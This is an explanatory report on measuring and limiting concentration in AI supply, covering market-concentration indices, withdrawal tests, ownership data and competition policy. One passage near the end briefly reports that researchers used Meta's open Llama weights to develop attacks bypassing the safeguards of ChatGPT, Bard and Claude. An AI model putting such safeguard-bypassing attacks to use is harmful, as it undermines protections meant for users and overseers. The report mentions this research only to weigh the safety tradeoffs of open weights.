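Congress was considering a narrower limit on the Pentagon in July. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence appropriation bill would prohibit designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Under that rule, the Pentagon could still take its business elsewhere, but it could no longer use the designation to make its contractors drop a supplier for refusing its terms.

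## Measuring control of AI provision

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how easily its hospitals could lose their AI services. It might start by counting the services, and would probably be reassured if it found 100, each with a different owner and 1% of use. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent, which runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. Here the HHI is 100 × 1² = 100, which is very low.

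Now suppose 60 of the services run on model A, 30 on model B and 10 on model C. At the model level, the HHI is 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600. If all three developers rent from one cloud company, the HHI at the cloud level is 10,000. The HHI therefore depends on the level at which it is measured, even for the same hospitals on the same day. Counting users has the same fault as counting services, because the cloud company could stop all 100 services even if it had no hospitals as customers.

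### Thresholds and assumptions

Dividing the HHI by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen units of use have the same supplier. In the example, the chance is 1% for services, 46% for models and 100% for clouds.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American competition authorities consider a market moderately concentrated if its HHI is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800. Six equal firms give an HHI of 1,667, which is moderately concentrated, and five give 2,000, which is highly concentrated. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market, though the companies can try to rebut this. The cut-offs are partly a matter of convention. The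 authorities adopted them in 1982, raised them in 2010 and returned to them in 2023.

The EU's merger guidelines are a little looser. According to the law firm Reed Smith, regulators are unlikely to object to a merger of competitors if the resulting HHI is below 1,000, between 1,000 and 2,000 with a rise of less than 250, or above 2,000 with a rise of less than 150. A draft revision from April 2026 would apply the 150 limit to any merger that leaves the combined firm with less than 50% of the market, according to Mondaq. On 4 December, Sofokleousin.gr's *Πράσινο φως σε μεγάλες συγχωνεύσεις στην ΕΕ* (2026) reported that the EU was due to approve its revision early the following week.

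A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, so a small purchase raises it only slightly. A company that bought the 100 services one at a time could own 51 of them, with the HHI at 2,650, before any single purchase met the American test. However, the American guidelines let the authorities examine a series of purchases as a whole.

The HHI's usefulness also depends on which market it measures. The model shares quoted earlier for business API use (32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google) give an HHI of at least 2,049, however the remaining 23% is divided. The computing that AI runs on looks less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25%. If the other four own equal amounts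 and the remaining 29% is widely scattered, the HHI is about 1,150.

But that figure includes Meta's chips, and Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI described the market in early 2026, so a vendor that lost its cloud provider couldn't have rented them. Using the HHI to measure choice assumes that customers could use any of the suppliers, that the suppliers are independent, and that each could serve more customers. Each of these assumptions can be false for AI.

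### The removal test

A more direct way to measure control is to suppose that one provider withdraws and work out what stops:

removal score = share of use that fails, or loses more than a stated amount of quality, a given time after the provider withdraws

The loss from refusal, described earlier, covers one customer. The removal score covers all of them at once. Here is how the 100 services might score if the ministry counts a service as lost when it stops or its accuracy falls by more than 10%:

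| Who withdraws | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service's vendor | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Developer of model A | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| Developer of model B | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| Developer of model C | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Cloud company | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| Chip designer | 0 | 0 | 20% |

If model A were lost, 15 of its 60 services would switch at once to a tested backup. Another 30 would move within a month and ten more within a year, leaving five without a replacement. Model C reads genetic tests, and only two of its ten services would find a replacement within a year, leaving eight. Losing model A is therefore much worse after a day, but losing model C is worse after a year, even though A has six times the use. The chip designer's 20% is again based on chips lasting five years.

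The test needs a column for each period because a provider's power depends on how long it can keep refusing. The ministry also needs to state how much loss of quality it will tolerate, because if it tolerated none, nearly every switch would count as a failure. Finally, it needs to weight the services, since an hour without triage matters more than a week without invoice coding.

The month column optimistically assumes that models B and C have room for every service that leaves A. If their developers have spare capacity for only 20 services, 40 of A's 60 are still down after a month instead of 15. All 45 vendors that planned to move could truthfully tell the ministry that they had a backup, but most of their plans would fail because they all relied on the same spare computers.

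Spare computing capacity may be hard to find. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% that year in the hourly price of renting AI chips. In an emergency, a developer could pause some of its research and training to serve a rival's customers, though it might not want to. OpenAI used roughly half its computing for research and training in 2025.

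Outages provide some data for the first column. In October 2025, a fault in one Amazon cloud region disrupted more than a thousand companies for much of a day. But customers usually wait for an outage to end, so outages provide little evidence of how many could move elsewhere if they had to.

Detecting whether a provider has degraded a service without withdrawing it requires a different test. Besanson proposes sending identical requests at the same time of day through a company's own app and through the interface it sells to rivals, and repeating this for months. If requests through the rivals' interface are consistently slower or fail more often, the company may be favouring itself. The comparison is imperfect because the company's own app may add instructions, search tools or stored answers that it doesn't sell.

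### Blocking power

A supplier is pivotal if the others can't meet demand on their own. In the 1960s, the lawyer John Banzhaf developed an index of this kind of power for voting. You list every group big enough to win and, for each member, count the groups that would lose if that member left. A member's Banzhaf index is its count divided by the total for all members.

His best-known case was the governing board of Nassau County, New York, where six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and needed 58 to pass a measure. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure by themselves. The member with 21 votes had 18% of the total but could never change the result, because adding those votes to the votes of one of the largest members and both of the smallest gave at most 56.

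The same arithmetic works for computing capacity. If developers X, Y and Z can supply 45, 40 and 15 units, the HHI is 3,850, regardless of how much capacity the hospitals need.

| Units needed | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When the hospitals need 50 units, any two developers can supply them, so Z has as much control as X even though it has only a third of X's capacity. At 80 units, the hospitals need both X and Y but not Z, so Z can't block anything. At 90 units, they need all three, and Z can stop the whole system by itself.

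The Banzhaf index is the same at 50 units and at 90, although at 50 the hospitals could withstand losing any one developer. The index doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every combination of suppliers equal weight, whereas in practice all three normally supply. The removal test is therefore better for assessing a single withdrawal, but the list of combinations is more useful for identifying groups. At 50 units, any two developers could block the hospitals by refusing together, so it matters whether two of them share an owner or take orders from the same government.

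European competition law already considers more than market share. Guidelines adopted in September 2026 treat a market share of 50% or more, held over time, as evidence that a firm is dominant, and treat dominance as unlikely below 40%. But Dechert's *‘Abuse Of Dominance’ Guidelines Adopted* (2026) explains that a firm with less than 40% can still be dominant if customers generally depend on it or its competitors have little capacity. Mondaq's *EU Merger Control Reimagined* (2026) reports that the draft merger guidelines also consider pivotal capacity and common shareholdings.

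### Ownership chains

Finding shared owners means tracing control through chains of holding companies, like the one the Van Sweringen brothers used to control their railroads.

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The Network of Global Corporate Control*, measured who controlled 43,060 transnational corporations. Using records from 2007, they traced ownership links among about 600,000 companies and people, and calculated how much of the corporations' revenue each shareholder could control, directly or through other companies. The top 737 shareholders together had 80% of the control. A core of 147 companies, which largely owned one another, together had nearly 40%, and most of these companies were financial institutions.

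The calculation depends on the rule used to convert shares into control. One rule gives a majority shareholder all the control, and another gives each shareholder control in proportion to its stake. The paper found that control was highly concentrated under all three rules it used.

Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems, objected that owning shares in a company isn't the same as controlling it. Fund managers hold many shares on behalf of savers and may not try to influence the business. The data also don't show that the 147 companies act together. Lehman Brothers ranked among the 50 most powerful holders a year before it collapsed.

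Later research partly answers the objection about fund managers. Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo (2017) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together were the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies, and that each coordinated its votes centrally. The three firms mostly voted with management, so they seem to have real power that they seldom use against it.

Ownership data also don't capture a supplier's control over companies that depend on it. For example, court filings reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no board seat. An analysis based on voting rights would count Google as having no control, even though Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google. A useful measure of control would have to include supply contracts as well as shares.

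### How good the AI data are

Business surveys are the usual source for claims about who leads the AI market. The best-known come from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, the top-ranked company in them. That doesn't make the results wrong, but independent researchers can't check the individual answers. Menlo surveys managers who buy AI for companies, which leaves out consumers and most public bodies. Its December 2025 report measured spending and gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, but a developer with high prices will have a larger share of spending than of use.

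Web traffic has similar problems. Vipra and Korinek compared chatbots by their estimated visits in July 2023, and OpenAI was well ahead. Visits don't include software that calls a model directly, so they can't be used to tell what the hospital's scan reader runs on. Brookings, which published the paper, discloses that it receives funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, and says donors don't influence its findings.

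OpenRouter's logs record what customers send to each model, which is better evidence than survey answers. But OpenRouter is useful mainly to developers who like to compare cheap models, and large companies with their own contracts have little reason to use it. In late 2025, about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter went to open-weight models. In Menlo's July 2025 survey, open models handled 13% of business AI work. Both figures may be accurate for the customers they cover. OpenRouter also benefits if people believe that using many models is the norm, because it earns fees when they do so.

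Downloads of open models are a poor measure of use. A hospital might download a model once and run it for five years, while a software company's automated tests download the same model every night. In the first year, Hugging Face would count one download for the hospital and 365 for the software company. Its count doesn't show how many patients a model serves, and it leaves out copies that people get elsewhere. Hugging Face also has an interest in high counts, as does Nvidia, which has agreed to buy it and sells the chips that run the models.

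Epoch AI sells neither chips nor cloud services, but OpenAI funded the development of its FrontierMath benchmark. Its ownership figures combine company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that it assigns ownership informally, that outside investors own part of some data centres, and that a significant minority of chips belong to customers it groups as "Other". The data leave out chips smuggled into China and count every chip a cloud company rents out as that company's own. They also measure chips by their maximum speed on one kind of arithmetic, which may not match their speed on real work.

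The figures for chip use are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers five American developers and no Chinese ones, and often has to infer their computing use from electricity consumption or spending.

Records of investments are public but go out of date quickly. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek listed Alphabet, Salesforce and Zoom as the large technology companies that had invested in Anthropic. That same month, Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Such announcements often give only a maximum, so the money may arrive later or not at all. A list of purchases can also miss a change of control. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid to license its models without buying the company.

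### Use and ownership side by side

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at the end of 2025, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The middle column, with 90% intervals in brackets, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Company | Used by its AI lab | Owned by the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Very little |
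| Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | About 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Very little |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | About 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Most of what it used |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | No estimate | About 7 together |

The 7 million figure is the five big owners' 71% minus the holdings of Google and Meta. OpenAI may have used more computing than any other lab, though its uncertainty interval overlaps with Google's. It owned almost none of the computing it used.

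The five labs together used about 6.1 million chips' worth of computing. That is 38% of the 16 million running if chips take three months to install, and about half of the running total if they take six. The labs' share may be growing, since OpenAI's computing quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates, as a naive illustration, that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's AI computing and those growth rates continued, they would have about 80% within five years. They could reach that share while still renting nearly all of their computing.

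These figures are still not enough to calculate a removal score. If Google withdrew only its own models, 20% of business API use would be at risk. Anthropic rents computing mainly from Amazon and Google, so if Google also withdrew its computing and Claude couldn't run without it, the figure would be 52%. OpenAI signed a cloud contract with Google in 2025, and if its models depended on that too, the figure would be 77%. The range is wide because the developers don't publish how much of their service runs in each cloud or how quickly they could move it.

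### The smallest useful set of disclosures

To run the removal test, the ministry would need three facts from each AI service above a certain size:

- how much hospitals use it, and for what;
- which models and clouds it runs on;
- which substitute its vendor has tested, how long the switch took, and how much accuracy it lost.

It would need two more from each model developer and cloud company:

- which suppliers it depends on, and for what share of its capacity;
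- how much extra demand it could take on within a day, a month and a year.

With only the first three, the ministry would miss any cloud that several models share, and it would count the same spare computers repeatedly. It wouldn't need prices, profits, the text of contracts or the inner workings of any model. It could also keep the answers confidential and publish only the scores, which would reveal less to competitors and attackers.

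Vendors will probably be optimistic about their backups. The ministry could check by having a few randomly chosen services run on their backups for an afternoon, with staff ready to take over. Several services should switch at the same time, since a backup that works for one may not be able to handle twenty at once.

Banks in the EU already report much of this. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. For critical functions, they record how hard each supplier would be to replace and whether they have a plan for leaving. The register doesn't record how much spare capacity the replacement suppliers have, so supervisors would have to ask those suppliers.

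## Policies for keeping AI provision plural

If a ministry learns from the removal test that one developer could stop half its hospitals' AI services, most of the policies open to it either make a supplier easier to leave or limit what the supplier can do to customers who stay. The rest are meant to bring in more suppliers.

### Making suppliers easier to leave

Portability rules let customers take their data and settings to a competitor. Interoperability rules require competing products to work together. Both make switching easier, and interoperability also weakens the advantage of a company that owns the device or platform people already use.

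Telephone regulation is an encouraging precedent. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes how American regulators made local telephone companies connect their networks, so that customers of a new company could still call everyone else. Regulators also made companies let customers keep their numbers when they switched to a competitor, so they didn't have to give all their contacts a new one. Switching AI services may be harder, because instructions tuned to one model may work badly on another, while a telephone number works the same way on every network.

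The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since September 2025. A provider can demand at most two months' notice and normally has to complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for the switch, but it can still charge its costs for transferring data between two clouds that a customer uses at the same time, as a hospital may have to do to keep a backup ready. Customers can take their own data and the data generated by their use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets. A vendor could therefore probably take the examples it used to fine-tune a model, but not the fine-tuned model itself.

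The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes stricter duties on companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers. In July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must do for its AI rivals. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), Google must let competing assistants use Android's voice activation and take actions in other apps, as its own assistant, Gemini, can. It must also share anonymised data on what people search for and click on, including with AI services that search the web. Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants* gives the deadlines as January 2027 for the data and July 2027 for Android. Google has appealed and asked the court for interim relief.

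The DMA may next cover cloud services. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both companies' clouds are gatekeepers too, although neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that a final decision was due within weeks. Microsoft objects that regulators are ignoring Google's growing strength in the cloud market.

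Britain has been more cautious. An inquiry by its competition authority recommended investigating both clouds under a similar law, but in March 2026 the authority settled for discussing voluntary steps with the two companies. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) reports that the authority now proposes to regulate Microsoft's business software instead, which would let it address the terms for using that software in rival clouds. Its final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

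These laws work slowly. Google has had to comply with the DMA since March 2024, but Android will open to rival assistants more than three years after that date, if it opens at all. Companies can also comply formally while still discouraging users from leaving. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, accused six gatekeepers of this in November 2026. It claims, for example, that Microsoft opens some links in its own browser even when the user has chosen another (Infobae, *Consumidores europeos acusan a Microsoft, Apple y Meta de cumplir solo en*, 2026). Microsoft replied that it was working with the Commission to comply fully.

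The penalties may be too small to change this. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* reports that Google's DMA fines in 2026 total €890 million, roughly a day's revenue for its parent company.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a more ambitious rule for data. Competitors would have to train a shared model through federated learning, with each keeping its own customers' records on its own computers. This would stop one company from keeping all the benefit of what it learns from its users, but every competitor would depend on the same model and probably inherit its mistakes.

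### Equal access

A non-discrimination rule requires a supplier to serve its rivals on the same terms as its own products. It targets foreclosure, such as when a developer slows down a scan reader that competes with its own. Railways and electricity companies have long had such duties. Vipra and Korinek point out that American electricity law forbids undue preference in rates and service, and think access to foundation models may become important enough to justify similar treatment.

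A rule requiring a developer to charge every product the same fee may not stop it from driving out rivals. Suppose a developer charges every legal-research product $20 per user, including its own, and then raises the fee to $60. A rival that sells at $70 has $10 left for everything else. The developer's own product pays the same fee, but the money stays within the company, so the developer can let that product record a loss until the rival gives up. A regulator may therefore have to control the fee itself or require a minimum gap between the fee and the developer's own retail price.

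The regulator also has to check speed, capacity and access to new models. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the regulator may depend on complaints from companies that are afraid to report a supplier they need.

European competition law has moved towards equal access. Under guidelines from September 2026, a dominant company that has built an API for others to use may break the law by restricting access, even if the API isn't indispensable. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) adds that favouring one's own products is now a separate category of abuse. In June 2026, the Commission used competition law to make Meta readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, pending a full decision. But these duties apply only to dominant companies. On the figures quoted earlier, no model developer has reached 40% of business API use, so a regulator would have to show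 that customer lock-in or something else made a developer dominant.

American law offers less help in keeping AI provision plural. Vipra and Korinek suggest using the essential facilities doctrine, which would force a monopolist to give competitors access to something they need to compete. But the Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognised this doctrine, and it has been reluctant to make companies deal with their rivals.

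### Separating model supply from other products

Structural separation bars a supplier from competing with its customers, which removes its motive to shut them out. Narechania and Sitaraman mainly propose separating cloud computing from the models and products that run on it. They prefer this to equal-access rules because a regulator only has to establish which businesses a company owns, rather than monitor how quickly it answers rivals' requests.

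Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which aimed to stop American railways from carrying goods they had an interest in, so that a railway with a coal mine couldn't favour its own coal. The history is less encouraging than they suggest, because in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry the coal of a company whose shares it owned, provided the company was genuinely separate. An AI rule that didn't cover shareholdings would leave the same loophole.

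The 1984 break-up of AT&T, which Vipra and Korinek cite, went further by separating long-distance calls from the local networks. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to under 60% in ten years. But the local companies remained near-monopolies, and one of them bought what was left of AT&T in 2005.

Separation can also raise prices. In the earlier example of the medical model and the imaging product, hospitals paid more when the two had separate owners, unless those owners agreed on a better contract. Vipra and Korinek list barring cloud companies from investing in developers as an option, but developers would then lose some of their richest backers, and there might be fewer developers as a result.

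Neither the EU nor the United States currently requires AI companies to separate these businesses. Vipra and Korinek support break-ups only as a last resort.

### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Merger review addresses concentration that comes from acquisitions rather than a company's own growth. It works best before a deal closes, because staff and technical secrets may already have moved by the time a court undoes the deal. But many AI deals don't look like mergers. Typically, a cloud company buys a minority stake in a developer, which then spends much of the money on the cloud company's computing services.

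In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received significant equity, shares of revenue, and some consultation or exclusivity rights. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, reduce other firms' access to computing and engineers, and give the investors sensitive information about the developers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

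The British authority examined the same three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that it had no power to review them as mergers. It accepted that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policy since 2019, but didn't find that this influence had since become control. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. So the law can cover deals in which nobody buys a company, but it may miss an investor whose influence comes from a computing contract.

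### Adding suppliers

Governments can also pay for alternatives. Public computing lowers the cost of entry, so a new developer could train its model without a rich investor. A public model gives customers a fallback. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a public cloud could restrain private clouds' prices even with a small share of the market. Some of their evidence comes from Minneapolis, where the city's rubbish collectors became more productive after the city brought in private competitors. That supports competition between public and private services, but it shows a private competitor improving a public service, while they mainly hope that a public service will improve private ones.

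The United States has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource since 2024. Narechania and Sitaraman feared that such a scheme would just buy computing for researchers from the same few cloud companies. They would like universities, non-profits and the government to own a research cloud as a cooperative. The EU funds "AI Factories" around public supercomputers. In September 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters. It might be good enough to write a clinic's routine letters, but it is a fortieth the size of Kimi K3 and was well behind the best models when it came out.

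Subsidising customers is riskier than building an alternative. Xu and colleagues use an economic model to study a subsidy for each use of a foundation model. If the developer had been keeping its fee low so that a vendor would build up experience with its model, the subsidy can lead it to publish less and raise the fee by more than the subsidy, so the vendor pays more per use than before. In other cases everyone gains, so a government would need to know the developer's strategy to predict the result.

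Policies that support open weights reduce dependence on the company that trained the model. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the most capable open models may well lose the exemption.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will increase competition much, because the models still need chips and clouds that a few companies control. Cloud companies can sell their own imitations of open-source products, as Amazon did in 2019 when it launched a paid database service modelled on MongoDB. Open models have become much stronger since Narechania and Sitaraman wrote this in 2024, but their objection still holds.

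A government can keep a second supplier in business by splitting its orders. In 1984 the US Air Force began dividing its orders for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, after years of trouble with Pratt & Whitney as the only supplier. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled a cloud computing contract meant for a single company, and the following year it signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Under White House guidance from April 2025, agencies buying AI should protect themselves against lock-in, for instance by requiring that they can move their data and models.

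Splitting orders among suppliers costs more when each supplier has large fixed costs. It also achieves little if their products run on the same model, so the buyer has to ask which model each product uses. A government that can easily change suppliers can also more easily bypass one that refuses on principle, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Three programmes

The choice among these policies depends on why AI companies are large. Hanson thinks firms seldom grow huge on efficiency alone, so *How Lumpy AI Services?* mostly lists artificial advantages to remove. One is that large firms can avoid taxes on sales between companies by doing the work in-house. Suppose a government taxes every sale at 5%. A developer sells access to its model for $100, and a vendor sells the finished service for $200. Together they pay $15, whereas a merged company would pay $10. Germany had a tax like this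 until 1968, when it switched to value-added tax, which lets the vendor deduct the tax on what it buys. Many countries have already made this change, so they have little left to gain from this policy.

Hanson's last item, common carriage, is a duty to serve anyone who asks for service. It adds a regulation similar to the equal-access rules that Narechania and Sitaraman want.

Narechania and Sitaraman disagree with Hanson mainly about what would happen without intervention. They think a few companies would use their control of the chip, cloud and model layers against companies that build on them. They want rules set in advance, because a court case may end after the harmed rival has gone bankrupt. They answer the objection that AI changes too fast for such rules by arguing that the layers stay the same as products change. They accept that a badly designed rule could keep newcomers out.

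Vipra and Korinek put more weight on the cost of training. Breaking up a developer doesn't make training cheaper, and each new company would have to pay for its own models. Vipra and Korinek would accept that there may be few frontier developers, stop those developers from keeping challengers out, and regulate them somewhat like utilities. A regulator would set standards for reliability, privacy and equal access. It might also make developers spend a set proportion on safety research, much as banks must hold capital against their risks.

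Price caps are the weakest part of this programme, as Vipra and Korinek largely acknowledge. A regulator doesn't know what a model costs to run, and that cost changes every few months. If the regulator guarantees a 10% return on capital that costs the company 7%, the company gains $3 million a year from every extra $100 million it spends on data centres, whether or not they are needed. If the regulator sets the return too low, the company will invest too little. A low cap also removes the profit that would attract another developer.

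Hanson's programme probably won't be enough at the frontier, because training costs are the main pressure towards few providers. It looks more promising for firms that sell services on rented models. These firms can be small if rules and taxes don't penalise small firms, but they still need protection from the developers they rent from, so equal access is the most useful policy the three programmes share, though it is hard to enforce.

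### When safety rules reduce the number of providers

Audits and licences cost nearly the same for a small company as for a large one. In the earlier example, nineteen vendors could offer a service that cost each of them $1 million to adapt. If each also needed a $1 million audit, only thirteen could. A $50 million audit would add just 5% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion on training.

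This is a good argument for auditing the foundation model once rather than auditing every service built on it just as thoroughly. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, takes roughly this approach. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have revenue above $500 million. However, a generally safe model can still be dangerous in a particular product, so a scan reader, for example, needs some testing of its own.

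Audits can also help customers. In Burnat and Davidson's invented example, adding independent audits to easier switching cut the chance of harm to zero. But the example has only one vendor, so it can't show whether the cost of audits would drive other vendors out of the market.

The case for having few providers is that inspectors can watch three developers more closely than thirty. Vipra and Korinek add that developers in a close race may skimp on safety research. Open weights make oversight even harder, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Researchers used Meta's published Llama weights to develop attacks that bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

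Vipra and Korinek also give the counterargument that a dominant developer earns more and can use the money to build dangerous models sooner. It can also spend more on lobbying, so inspectors may watch it less strictly. Even with thirty developers, an inspector could check all their large training runs at the few clouds they would rent from. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring cloud or model companies to screen their customers, but note that this could make entry harder. Screening would also give the clouds an official reason to turn customers away, so customers would need a way to appeal.

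Competition law may prevent developers from slowing down together. If the three largest agreed not to train anything bigger for a year, they could breach the EU treaty, which specifically lists agreements that limit technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. In 1978 an American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that a professional body couldn't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

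If AI developers want a shared limit on development, they could avoid antitrust claims by asking governments to set it. The US Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects those companies from antitrust claims, though Congress designed this for national defence. The form of the limit also affects competition. A ceiling on the size of training runs would let smaller developers catch up, whereas a limit on how fast each developer may grow would preserve the leaders' advantage.

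Restricted release is a harder case. In September 2026 OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had a strong reason, since anyone who could use the full model to find security flaws could also use it to attack. But OpenAI chooses the testers, and a security company outside the group can't offer what a company inside it can.

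Publishing everything would be reckless, but a developer doesn't need full discretion over who gets access. It could publish its conditions for access, apply them to competitors as well as partners, and let an independent body hear appeals. That body would need experts who could judge the danger, and those experts would learn secrets that others might try to steal. Each additional user also increases the risk of a leak. For the most dangerous capabilities, it may be right to give access to very few users, no matter who selects them.

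### A legal-research service

Suppose a firm sells a legal research service to lawyers. The service runs on one developer's model, and 70% of its work comes through one orchestrator. It is worth $4 million a year to the firm. With a rival's model it would be worth $3.6 million a year, and switching would cost $600,000 and take four months.

The developer now demands the records of what lawyers search for, to train a competing product. Handing them over would cost the firm $1 million. If the firm refuses and the developer cuts it off without warning, it would lose $2.2 million: $400,000 from using a worse model for a year, $600,000 from switching and $1.2 million from four months without a service. The firm therefore gives in.

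| What changes | Loss in the year after the model stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.2 million |
| Portability cuts switching to $300,000 and three months | $1.6 million |
| The developer must give three months' notice | $1.3 million |
| Both | $0.7 million |

Neither rule is enough by itself, but with both the firm can refuse.

The orchestrator's owner could make the same demand. If the owner stopped sending work, the firm would lose 70% of $4 million, or $2.8 million. If an interoperability rule let lawyers move their saved instructions to another orchestrator, and half of the work came back that way, the firm would still lose $1.4 million. It would also need customers who buy from it directly, such as courts and government departments. If their work replaced enough of the orchestrator's to cut its share from 70% to 40%, then with the rule still in place the loss would fall to $0.8 million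 and the firm could refuse.

But if the developer owns the orchestrator, it could withdraw the model and the customers together. Even with all the changes above, the firm would keep only 80% of its work and would have to do it with the rival's model. That work would be worth $2.88 million a year. After paying $300,000 to switch, the firm would be about $1.4 million worse off, so it would still have to hand over the records. In this case, separating the orchestrator from the model's developer would let the firm refuse, though it would do little without the other changes.

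The remaining policies matter less for this demand. An equal-access rule would stop the developer from singling the firm out, but not from demanding records from every customer. Merger review helps by keeping the developer from buying the rival. Open weights become important if the rival also refuses to serve the firm. If the service would be worth $3 million a year on an open model, then with notice and portability the firm would lose $1.3 million instead of everything. Public computing could let it run the model if the commercial clouds also refused to serve it.

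The EU's Data Act already provides some of the portability. But it mainly covers customers who choose to leave, and doesn't give the firm a general right to three months' notice when a supplier drops it. The firm would have to negotiate that notice in its contract, preferably before building its product around the model, because afterwards the developer has little reason to agree.
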